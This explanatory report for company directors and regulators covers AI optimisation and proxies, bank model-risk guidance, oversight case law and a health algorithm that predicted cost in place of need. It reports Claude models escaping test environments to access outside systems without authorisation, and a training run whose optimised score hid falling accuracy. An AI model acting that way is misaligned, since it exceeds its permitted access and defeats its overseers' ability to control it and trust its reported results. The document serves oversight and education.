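# What boards and senior regulators must understand about optimization to oversee AI risk

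## What overseers do and what it means to optimise a system

Company directors and the heads of regulatory agencies decide whether an organisation may use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, on what terms, and when it must stop. Few of them could build such a system or check its code. Optimisation is the technical topic that bears most directly on their decisions, because it is how developers make nearly all current AI systems. Developers choose a quantity, and a computer searches for the system settings that make it as large or as small as possible. The finished system's behaviour depends heavily on the quantity and the examples the developers used. An overseer (a director or senior regulator who must judge an AI system without being a technical specialist) can ask about both in ordinary language.

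Many directors doubt that their boards are ready to oversee AI. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* asked about 600 directors of US public companies to name up to three skills their board needed to strengthen, and 71% named AI. Only 27% rated specialised expertise, such as AI or cybersecurity, as very important in the next board candidate, while 81% rated cultural fit with the board as very important. The survey records directors' opinions of their own boards and does not measure anyone's knowledge. Still, boards that recruit this way will mostly have to rely on their current members to learn what they need to oversee AI.

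### Who decides what

Banks have relied on quantitative models for decades, and their supervisors have written down who should do what. *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), from the international Financial Stability Board, makes the board of directors responsible for approving a written statement of the firm's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk it is willing to accept in pursuit of its goals. The statement should be clear enough for others to see a breach. The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer help to draft it and then turn it into limits for each part of the business. For example, the board of a lender that screens applicants with an AI model might approve a ceiling on yearly losses from defaults, and management might then cap the size of loan that the model can approve without a human signature.

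Senior management runs the system day to day, and the board holds management to account when it breaches a limit. The board can also refuse a project or order it to stop. At some firms, senior management approves the statement and the board only "receives" or "notes" it. The Financial Stability Board observed that boards tend to understand the statement better when they approve it themselves, though it gave no figures.

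Validators check the model itself, since neither the board nor management is well placed to do so. They examine, independently of the developers, whether the model does what the firm uses it for and where its limits lie. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US banking agencies issued jointly in April 2026, describes the standard for such review as "effective challenge". The reviewers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to force changes. An expert analyst who reports to the head of the development team lacks independence, for example, and an outside reviewer has no standing if nobody has to answer their objections. Internal audit separately judges whether the whole process of validation and control is rigorous, without repeating it.

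Regulators oversee a firm from outside. Their examiners can read its board papers and minutes, and the Financial Stability Board advises them to look there for signs that directors did more than "rubber stamp" a recommendation. The US guidance creates no enforceable standards, but the agencies can still act against a bank whose poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. According to the Federal Reserve guidance, even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if people apply it to the wrong purpose. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, so it offers little more than useful vocabulary for overseeing those systems.

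On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six of the companies that build the most capable AI models signed an accord with the White House that divides the work in a similar way. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these and ensures that someone fixes the problems they find. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. It therefore reproduces a bank's internal arrangement but not the outside examiner, who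 can restrict the bank whether or not its board agrees.

### Training, worked through on ten loans

A model is a rule that turns inputs into an output, such as an estimate, a label or a passage of text. The rule contains adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers using a collection of past cases, called the training data, to make a chosen quantity, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. Optimisation is the search for the numbers that do this best.

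Suppose that a bank has records of ten loans. Borrowers repaid eight of them and defaulted on two. The model is as simple as a model can be: one number, p, which serves as the predicted chance of default for every loan. Count a repaid loan as 0 and a default as 1. The objective is to make the summed squared error as small as possible. For each loan, take the difference between p and the outcome, square it, and add up the ten results:

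E(p) = 8p² + 2(1 − p)²

At p = 0.1, the repaid loans contribute 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 and the defaults contribute 2 × 0.81 = 1.62, for a total of 1.70. The total is 0.32 + 1.28 = 1.60 at p = 0.2 and 0.72 + 0.98 = 1.70 at p = 0.3. Training sets p to 0.2 because the total equals 10(p − 0.2)² + 1.60, which is lowest at that value.

A computer cannot try every possible setting of a larger model, so it reduces the error step by step. Starting from p = 0.5, it calculates the slope of the error, 20p − 4, which is 6 at this point. The slope is positive, so the computer lowers the error by reducing p a little. If each step is a fiftieth of the slope, p moves from 0.5 to 0.38, then to 0.308, and so on towards 0.2. Training a large neural network works the same way, with billions of numbers at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls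 these numbers weights. They are the strengths of the connections between many simple processing units, and training adjusts them when the model makes mistakes.

This procedure uses only the error formula and the ten loans. A different formula can give a very different model. If the developers had added up the sizes of the differences between p and the outcomes, without squaring them, the total would have been 8p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 6p, which is smallest at p = 0.

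| Predicted chance of default, p | Summed squared error | Summed plain error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.70 | 2.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 3.80 |

The second model predicts that nobody will default. Both formulas look like reasonable measures of accuracy, and a director who heard only that the model "minimises prediction error" could not tell which one the developers had used. Different loans would also change the result. Ten loans from a recession year, five of them in default, would give p = 0.5 under the squared error.

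The bank wants to avoid losses, keep good customers and treat applicants lawfully. A computer can only optimise something it can calculate, so developers have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the bank wants. Here the proxy is the squared error on past defaults, which matches the bank's aims only loosely. For example, a borrower who defaults in the first month counts exactly as much as one who defaults with a single payment left. How much this mismatch matters depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the process searches for options that score well. Billions of adjustable numbers give the search far more room than one does, and a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it is used as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law.

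Generalisation is how far behaviour learned from training examples carries over to new cases. The figure of 0.2 describes the ten old loans well, but it may not describe next year's. Next year's borrowers may differ from these ten, and even if they do not, ten loans are a very small sample. If the true default rate were one in ten, a random set of ten loans would still contain two or more defaults about a quarter of the time, and training could not correct for that bad luck.

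### How developers train a language model

The loan model had one objective, but a current language model, the kind behind chat assistants, is trained in several stages, each with its own objective.

The first is pre-training, which adjusts the model's weights over an enormous quantity of text so that it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to answer a question. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and responds with the same question about Germany and Italy. In the training text, one quiz question usually follows another, so this response does well on the objective the developers set.

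To get the model to give answers, developers next train it on pairs of instructions and good responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The objective is still to predict the next token; only the examples change. This teaches the form of a good response more dependably than the judgement behind it. Verma trained a model on thousands of records in which an expert searched the web, found the results thin, searched again and only then answered. Given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It could produce text that looked like the expert's work, but it had not learned the expert's sense of when to keep searching.

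In the third stage, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes the usual next steps. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences. They then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far the tuning can move it from its earlier state. This method relies on two proxies, since people's preferences stand in for the quality of an answer and the reward model's score stands in for those preferences. Some developers leave out the reward model and tune the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, describes one such method.

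In the last stage, the model attempts tasks that a computer program can score, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing software that must pass a set of tests. Training makes the attempts that score well more likely. In the simplest version, which the *OLMo-Detect* recipe uses, an attempt either passes or fails. Learning from scored attempts is called reinforcement learning, a term that also covers the tuning against a reward model.

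| Stage | Training material | Objective | What the developers hope for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Vast quantities of text | Predict the next token | Broad knowledge |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Instructions with good responses | Predict the next token of the response | Answers in a useful form |
| Learning from human ratings | Pairs of answers, one preferred | Score well on predicted preferences | Answers that help people |
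| Reinforcement learning on scorable tasks | Problems with a checking program | Pass the check | Correct solutions |

A checking program is unaffected by flattery and confident prose, but it is still a proxy and can check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the score that training was optimising stayed at 0.50 while the model's accuracy, measured by exact matches with the right answers, fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Anyone who watched only that score would have missed the decline. Verma worked with one to eight processors, far below the scale of the leading developers, and a single run is not enough to establish how often this happens to them.

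The question "What did you optimise?" therefore has several answers for a language model. A vendor who answers "helpfulness" has given a hoped-for result from the right-hand column of the table, and the overseer still needs to know the objective listed beside it. The firm that buys the model may also train it further on its own documents, with yet another objective.

### Systems that predict and systems that act

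A firm usually approves an AI system rather than a model alone. Developers build the system by combining one or more models with other components, such as a chat window, filters that block harmful content, and access to databases. The loan model becomes part of a system once the bank connects it to an application form and decides what happens at each level of predicted risk.

Some AI systems make predictions and leave the action to a person, while others act themselves. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for its chapter on the national AI initiative cover both, defining AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The difference matters a great deal for oversight. If a model puts an applicant's chance of default at 0.2, a loan officer sees that number and may notice if it makes no sense. An agent is an AI system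 that takes actions in several steps, such as sending messages or running software. A bank's agent might read the application, request documents, query a credit database and send the refusal. A mistake at the second step carries into the third, and the refusal may reach the applicant before anybody has looked at it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that agents carry heightened risks because people have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm.

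A language model that drafts letters for an employee to check and send can become the core of an agent without any change to its weights. This happens when developers add software that lets it plan, use tools and send the letters itself. Approval for drafting therefore does not settle whether the model may be used as an agent.

Harm of this kind has already occurred. Mascellino reported that Anthropic, a signatory to the White House accord, had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. A model that could only return text to a tester could not have done this.

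### Three questions

An overseer can ask three questions about any of these systems, whether it is a single number fitted to ten loans or an agent built on a language model.

1. What did the developers optimise, and on which examples?
2. How well does that quantity stand for what we want?
3. Will the behaviour hold in use?

For the loan model, the answer to the first question is the squared error on ten past loans. The answer to the second depends on whether avoiding such errors also avoids losses and unfair refusals, which directors can debate without mathematics. The answer to the third depends on who applies for loans next year, and the bank's lending staff may know more about that than the people who trained the model.

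## What supervisors and courts expect overseers to understand

An overseer who asks what the developers optimised also has to recognise a poor answer. Bank supervisors, lawmakers and judges have long had to decide how much directors must know about specialists' work, and they have not agreed. Some rules require directors to have the knowledge themselves, while others require only that the board arrange to hear about serious problems. The current US guidance on bank models gives boards no tasks. Most of these rules predate current AI systems or exclude some of them, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork.

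### The US guidance of 2011

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017 with minor changes. The agencies have since replaced it, but its account of how models go wrong is still the clearest starting point for a director.

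SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be entirely qualitative, such as an expert's opinions, as long as the output was a quantity. A model had three components: one that delivered data and assumptions, one that turned them into estimates, and one that turned the estimates into information a business could use. The one-number loan model fits this definition easily. It takes in ten loan records and produces the figure 0.2, and a loan officer receives a report on what the figure means.

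A language model that drafts letters doesn't fit the definition well, because its useful output is text. If the bank used the same model to score complaints from 1 to 10, the definition would arguably cover it. The agencies left qualitative approaches outside the guidance but still wanted banks to control them rigorously.

On this account, model risk comes mainly from error and misuse. An error is a fault in the model, which can enter at any point from design to implementation. The developers of the loan model, for example, might have chosen the plain-error formula and produced a model that predicts no defaults. Misuse means applying a sound model to cases it does not suit. The figure of 0.2 might be right for personal loans and badly wrong for loans to small businesses. A bank may extend a model in this way deliberately, when it launches a new product, or without noticing, when its customers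 or markets change. Validators can find many errors by examining the model, but misuse often results from decisions that business managers make after the validators have finished.

The agencies judged a model's accuracy against its intended business use as well as its design objective. A model can therefore do very well on its objective and still count as faulty if that objective is a poor proxy for what the bank needs. The agencies also told banks to identify, justify and document any data proxies. A lender with no record of how applicants repaid earlier loans might use their telephone bills instead, and would have to explain why they are a reasonable substitute.

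SR 11-7 already made effective challenge its main safeguard and assigned it to "objective, informed parties". It notes that the people who use a model know the business well but are unlikely to dispute results that favour them, and tend to focus on whatever affects their own pay or performance figures. They may also decide that model risk is low because the results look good for the bank. A sales manager who earns a bonus on each loan has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many. A board therefore learns very little about a profitable model from hearing that nobody in the business has raised concerns about it.

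The board was "ultimately responsible" for how the bank managed model risk, although it would normally delegate the work to senior management. Managers had to ensure effective challenge, review the findings of validators and auditors, and report regularly to the board on significant model risk. Directors had to ensure the risk was "within their tolerance" and direct changes where appropriate. The board or its delegates also had to approve the bank's model risk policies and review them every year.

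SR 11-7 required directors to judge whether the bank's model risk, both from individual models and from all of them together, was more than they were willing to accept. It did not require them to analyze models themselves, but that judgment is hard to make without some idea of how models fail. The agencies wanted the whole framework to rest on an understanding of model risk, though they set no test of whether directors had it.

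Supervisors did consider how directors might acquire this understanding. Modellers and decision makers often have different backgrounds and may interpret the same report differently, so the guidance called for clear reports that give a range of estimates under different assumptions. A director who sees only that the loan model predicts a 20% default rate cannot tell how much that figure depends on the assumptions. If the report adds that the same method gives 50% on loans from a recession year, the director can ask which kind of year the bank is planning for.

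### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from industry and advances in modelling. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the idea of effective challenge but narrows several definitions.

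| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | A complex quantitative method of this kind, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including harm to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Who provides effective challenge | "Objective, informed parties" | "Objective experts" |
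| The bank's board of directors | Ultimately responsible; keeps model risk within its tolerance | No mention |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

SR 26-2 never mentions a bank's board of directors. Its governance section calls for clear roles and accountability but lets each bank decide who holds them. Directors still answer for the bank under company law and other banking rules, but an examiner who wants to ask them about their tolerance for model risk can no longer point to a sentence in the guidance that makes it their responsibility.

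The change from "informed parties" to "experts" may matter less than it seems. SR 11-7 already required challengers to have technical knowledge and modelling skills, which most directors lack. Under either wording, a director's natural role is to find out whether qualified people have challenged the model and whether management acted on their findings.

The exclusion of generative and agentic AI has larger consequences. The agencies said they excluded such models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and a footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its general risk management. Other AI models, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, remain in scope. If an agent asks an applicant for documents, obtains a score from that model and sends the refusal, SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the agent. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management*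 (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future".

Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from SR 26-2. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk, which had informed both examiners and banks, and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. There is a reasonable case for loosening the rules. A practice that suits a large trading bank may waste money at a small lender, and revalidating harmless models takes validators' time away from dangerous ones. In 2025 the OCC had to explain that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, presumably because some had thought it did.

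Under SR 26-2, validation normally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to add controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. A director can ask whether anyone independent validated a system, including a language model, before it went live and, if not, what limits applied in the meantime.

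### Australia's finding about boards

The US agencies removed boards from their guidance in the same month that Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, which supervises the soundness of financial firms, put boards at the front of its own. APRA (2026) wrote specifically about AI to all the banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees it supervises. It reported that boards were keenly interested in what AI could do for productivity and customers, but many were "still developing the technical literacy" they needed to challenge management effectively on AI risks. Boards also relied too much on presentations and summaries from vendors, and paid too little attention to risks such as unpredictable model behaviour or the effect on critical operations.

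APRA based this finding on a review of selected large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees in late 2025. In its letter, APRA does not say how many firms it reviewed or how it assessed what directors knew, and "many" could mean anything from a sizeable minority to nearly all. The review also left out smaller firms, which APRA thinks may be at an earlier stage with AI. Still, APRA dealt directly with the firms it reviewed, and its judgement is consistent with what directors told PwC about their own boards.

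Vendor presentations cause trouble because the vendor decides which tests to show and usually wants to make a sale. Even an honest presentation can leave out what matters most to the buyer, because the vendor may not know which of the buyer's operations would stop if the system failed. A director who has only the vendor's summary will struggle to think of questions it does not already answer.

The letter sets two minimum expectations for boards. Directors must understand AI well enough to set strategic direction and to provide effective challenge and oversight. They must also oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite. That strategy must include monitoring that extends to outside suppliers, and it must clearly define what triggers action when a system does not work as expected. For example, an insurer that uses AI to sort claims might decide that staff will take over the sorting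 if reviewers find that more than a set share of the claims the system rejected were valid.

APRA defines the necessary knowledge by its purpose and does not specify a course or qualification. This is sensible, since the directors of a bank that uses AI for lending need to know more about AI than those of a firm that uses it to transcribe meetings. But it also makes it easy for a board to persuade itself that it knows enough. APRA expects boards to provide effective challenge themselves, whereas the US agencies assign this to experts. It does not explain how much of it directors can delegate.

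An attachment for executives suggests that many boards cannot simply rely on their staff. APRA found that many internal audit and risk functions lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly for agents and automated decisions. Firms often checked a sample at a single point in time, which works poorly for systems whose behaviour changes. Few had continuous monitoring that would reveal a decline, and some treated AI risk as "just another technology". A board that receives a clean audit report under these conditions should ask what the auditors were able to test.

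Supplier contracts had similar gaps. APRA saw little evidence of terms that gave firms a right to audit, or that covered model updates and incident notification. Without such terms, a vendor can change a model after the board has approved it, and the approval then applies to a system the firm no longer uses.

APRA created no new standard for AI because its existing standards apply to any technology. But it warned that firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity will face stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, enforcement. Although APRA's letter and SR 26-2 are both guidance, this warning gives Australian directors more reason to take the letter seriously than American directors have to take SR 26-2 seriously.

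### Singapore, Britain, Canada and the European Union

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Boards and senior management are to oversee AI risks effectively, with clear accountabilities and a clear risk appetite (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Firms should meet the expectations in two sections of the guidelines from 7 October 2027 and in two more by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, lists oversight and risk management systems in the first phase, and AI life cycle controls and capability requirements in the second. It also confirms that the guidelines cover generative AI and agents, which MAS plans to discuss further with the industry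 in 2027.

This sequence requires directors to show effective oversight a year before the deadline for the controls and capabilities that would help them provide it. A board that waits until 2028 to find skilled staff could spend its first year of formal oversight relying on people who are still learning.

MAS published a draft for consultation in November 2025. According to *From principles to practice*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, financial institutions would list their uses of AI and rate each one by impact, complexity and reliance. Reliance meant how much autonomy the system had and how closely people supervised it. Letting a letter-drafting model send its own letters would therefore raise its rating, even if the model itself had not changed. Buying AI from a supplier would not reduce an institution's own accountability. Hogan Lovells described the recommendations as non-binding,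 but expected MAS to examine AI governance in its routine inspections.

The statement on model risk from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, is SS1/23. It took effect in May 2024 for banks with approval to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. It makes the board responsible for a firm-wide framework and a model risk appetite, and calls for the firm to name a senior manager accountable for the framework. It goes further than SR 11-7 on what directors should know: they should be able to challenge the outputs of the most material models and understand what those models can do, where they stop being reliable, and what would happen if they performed badly. This is close to a list of what a director needs to learn, and none of it requires the ability to build a model.

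Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions finished revising its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and the revision takes effect in May 2027. It explicitly counts AI and machine-learning methods as models, so a Canadian bank cannot exclude a system from the guideline merely because it learned from data. The regulator describes what it expects of boards in a separate guideline on corporate governance.

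The European Union comes closest to making directors' knowledge a binding legal requirement. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, covers risks from information and communication technology. Article 5(4) requires members of a firm's management body to keep their knowledge and skills current enough to understand and assess those risks and their effect on the firm's operations. They must take regular training in proportion to the risk. Directors cannot meet this duty by hiring a capable technology chief.

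DORA, however, is mainly about the security and continuity of computer systems. It clearly covers an AI model that fails, leaks data or is hacked. It is less clear whether it covers a model that runs without interruption but steadily refuses good customers because its developers chose a poor objective. Directors could complete all the training DORA requires, including on cyberattacks, without learning anything about proxies.

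The EU's AI Act addressed knowledge of AI more directly. The original Article 4, which applied from February 2025, required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. That wording fits a loan officer who uses a system better than a director who only approves it. The European Commission later proposed replacing this duty with one on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a board should check the current wording of Article 4 before basing a training programme on the original.

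### What company law adds

Supervisors' guidance applies only to the firms they supervise, which are mostly in finance, but company law applies to directors in every industry. The leading American cases come from Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated.

Shareholders in *In re Caremark* (1996) sued the directors of a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to resolve claims over improper payments to doctors. The Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. While explaining why the claim was weak, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system adequate to bring important matters to their attention. They would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone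 v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Courts have since treated ignoring clear warnings as a conscious failure to monitor.

Shareholders rarely won under this standard, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of a stronger claim. Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream, and in 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. The plaintiff alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes contained no sign that directors had heard about them. A lower court dismissed the case, citing, among other things, the company's safety manuals and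 inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for such a company and that safety systems run by management did not show that the directors had tried to oversee it. The ruling allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable, and the parties later settled.

The parallel with AI is clearest for a company whose main product is an AI system, or whose main business would be dangerous if an AI system failed. Its directors would be unwise to go without regular reports on the system's safety and a fixed time to discuss it. A Delaware court later applied similar reasoning to aircraft safety in a shareholder case against Boeing's directors.

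Neither *Caremark* nor *Marchand* requires directors to understand how a product works, so Blue Bell's directors did not need to know microbiology. Their duty is to act in good faith, and a board that sets up a sensible reporting system but misunderstands the reports will usually be safe from liability. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and on experts chosen with reasonable care.

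Delaware courts have also been reluctant to treat bad business outcomes as failures of oversight. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed the main oversight claims against directors of Citigroup over losses on subprime mortgages, because the duty to monitor does not make directors liable for misjudging business risk. In 2022 it dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers had used to reach its customers' systems. The board had paid little attention to cybersecurity, but the complaint did not show that the directors had acted in bad faith or let the company break the law. A claim over an AI system that illegally discriminates between loan applicants would therefore be closer to the Blue Bell case than a claim over one that lends to borrowers who don't repay. No settled line of Delaware cases yet applies these rules to AI.

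Australian law can demand more understanding from directors, as *ASIC v Healey* (2011) shows. The annual accounts of the Centro group, which owned shopping centres, classified about A$1.5 billion of one entity's short-term debt and about A$500 million of another's as long-term. They also failed to disclose guarantees worth about US$1.75 billion. The directors had approved the accounts after management and a large accounting firm had checked them. ASIC, the securities regulator, took the directors to court.

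Justice John Middleton of the Federal Court held that the directors had breached their duty of care and diligence. They did not need to be accountants, and they could delegate the preparation of the accounts and take advice on them. But they had to read the accounts, understand them and apply what they already knew about the company. The directors knew, or should have known, that large debts would soon fall due, and a careful reader with that knowledge would have asked why the accounts did not show it. The penalties were mild, and the non-executive directors were not fined or banned.

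The case turned partly on a statute that requires Australian directors to approve the accounts and declare their opinion of them. Directors have no equivalent duty to sign an AI test report, so the case does not establish that they must read and understand every technical document about an AI system. But the duty of care is general, and the reasoning could extend to an important AI system that comes to the board for approval. It would most naturally apply to an error that directors could have spotted with their own knowledge of the business. If a bank's directors know that it is about to start lending to small firms, and the board papers show that the developers tested the model only on salaried employees, they can see the problem without any mathematics.

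Delaware's *Caremark* doctrine mainly addresses boards that receive no information or ignore it, while Australia's *Healey* decision applies to a board that received the information and had good advisers but did not think about what it was reading. APRA's complaint about vendor presentations describes boards much more like the one in *Healey* than Blue Bell's.

### The White House accord

None of these rules was designed for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does address them, but only by agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the accord is not limited to future systems that surpass humans.

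Its four layers are the internal controls, checking team, external auditor and board committee already described. Mascellino gives the most detail on the internal controls. They should monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and in use, and cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The companies should also ensure that their models do not break into other computer systems.

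The committee is the part most relevant to directors. It hears directly from the control teams and auditors, which makes it harder for a chief executive to filter bad news. Blue Bell's board lacked this kind of channel. But Mascellino's account includes no requirement that committee members know anything about AI, and no level of risk at which they must halt a model. Independent directors with no technical background could receive every report on time and still not notice that a test had measured the wrong thing.

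Critics have concentrated on enforcement of the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory framework. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects in Brookings' *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define their own oversight. For example, if a company can decide what its auditor examines, it can satisfy the accord with a narrow audit of a control that was never in doubt. The existence of an audit would then be used as a proxy for the safety of the models, so the accord has a proxy problem as well as an enforcement problem.

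The accord's defenders can reply that public promises are easier to build on than private ones, and that the accord's measures may later become law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The companies have at least accepted dates by which outsiders can check whether they have hired auditors, as Stan reported.

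Company law might also give the accord force that its text lacks. If a signatory is a Delaware company, its committee's minutes would record which warnings the directors received, and shareholders could use those minutes to argue that the directors consciously ignored the warnings. Nobody has tested this argument in court, and it would cover only the company's own losses, because shareholders bring such claims on its behalf. If a model harmed outsiders at little cost to the company that built it, neither the accord nor *Caremark* would give those outsiders a remedy.

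## Finding out what a system was optimised for

An overseer's first task is to establish what the developers optimised. The information is usually scattered. The board paper states the system's purpose, the developers' documentation describes the training, and the operating team's targets are in a business plan that few directors have reason to read. An overseer can ask management to put all of it on one page.

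### Four lines on one page

The page needs four entries. Here they are for the bank's loan model, with invented details in the last two rows.

| What to write down | Who can usually supply it | The loan model |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose the board approved | The company secretary, from the board paper | Lend to people who will repay, and treat applicants lawfully |
| The quantity the developers trained the system on | The developers or the vendor | Squared error on past defaults |
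| The measure they used to choose between versions | The developers or the validators | Share of applications decided without staff |
| The business target of the team that runs it | The head of that team | Number of new loans each quarter |

The third entry is easy to overlook. Developers usually train several versions of a system, with different data or settings, and keep the one that does best on some measure. That measure may differ from the one they used in training. Suppose one version of the loan model predicts defaults slightly better but sends 30% of applications to staff, while another sends only 5%. If the bank picks the second to save staff time, it has optimised partly for speed. Both versions were trained on the squared error, so a director who asked only about training would not hear about this choice.

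The business target doesn't change the model's weights, but it affects how people use the model. A team that must make 5,000 loans a quarter has a reason to approve applicants with a predicted default risk of 0.25, even if the board intended a limit of 0.2.

The four entries will never match exactly, since developers have to work with proxies, so directors should ask management about a mismatch before treating it as a fault. Managers should be able to describe the cases in which two entries would lead to different decisions, and explain how they would notice if the system was handling those cases badly. In the loan example, only the approved purpose mentions lawful treatment, so a director should ask who checks for it.

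It is more worrying when the last three entries agree but differ from the purpose. The developers, the people who choose between versions and the managers who run the system will then all see good results despite the mismatch.

### A health programme that predicted cost

An unusually well-documented case of this comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

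The researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective and link them to medical records, which outsiders can seldom do. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to produce a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th, their own doctor considered whether to enrol them.

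Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the scores did not measure health need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

To estimate how this affected places on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the gap was, but a better model would probably not have closed all of it, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to predict, and those records would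 not be available to any model in advance.

The cause was the algorithm's training objective, which was to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Cost is a natural proxy for need because sicker people generally receive more care, and insurers already have the data. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients, although they could not separate these with their data. An algorithm that predicted costs correctly would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

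The algorithm predicted costs correctly. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. A director who asked for accuracy figures, even broken down by race, would have received reassuring ones. Accuracy measures how close the predictions come to the label, which is the outcome the developers chose to record, so it cannot show that they chose the wrong outcome. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls this a "label-matching" conception of accuracy and blames it for letting badly specified targets go undetected.

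The wider industry also judged these algorithms by cost. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used and ranked their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The care programmes also existed partly to save money. The overseer's page would have listed health need as the purpose and cost for every other entry.

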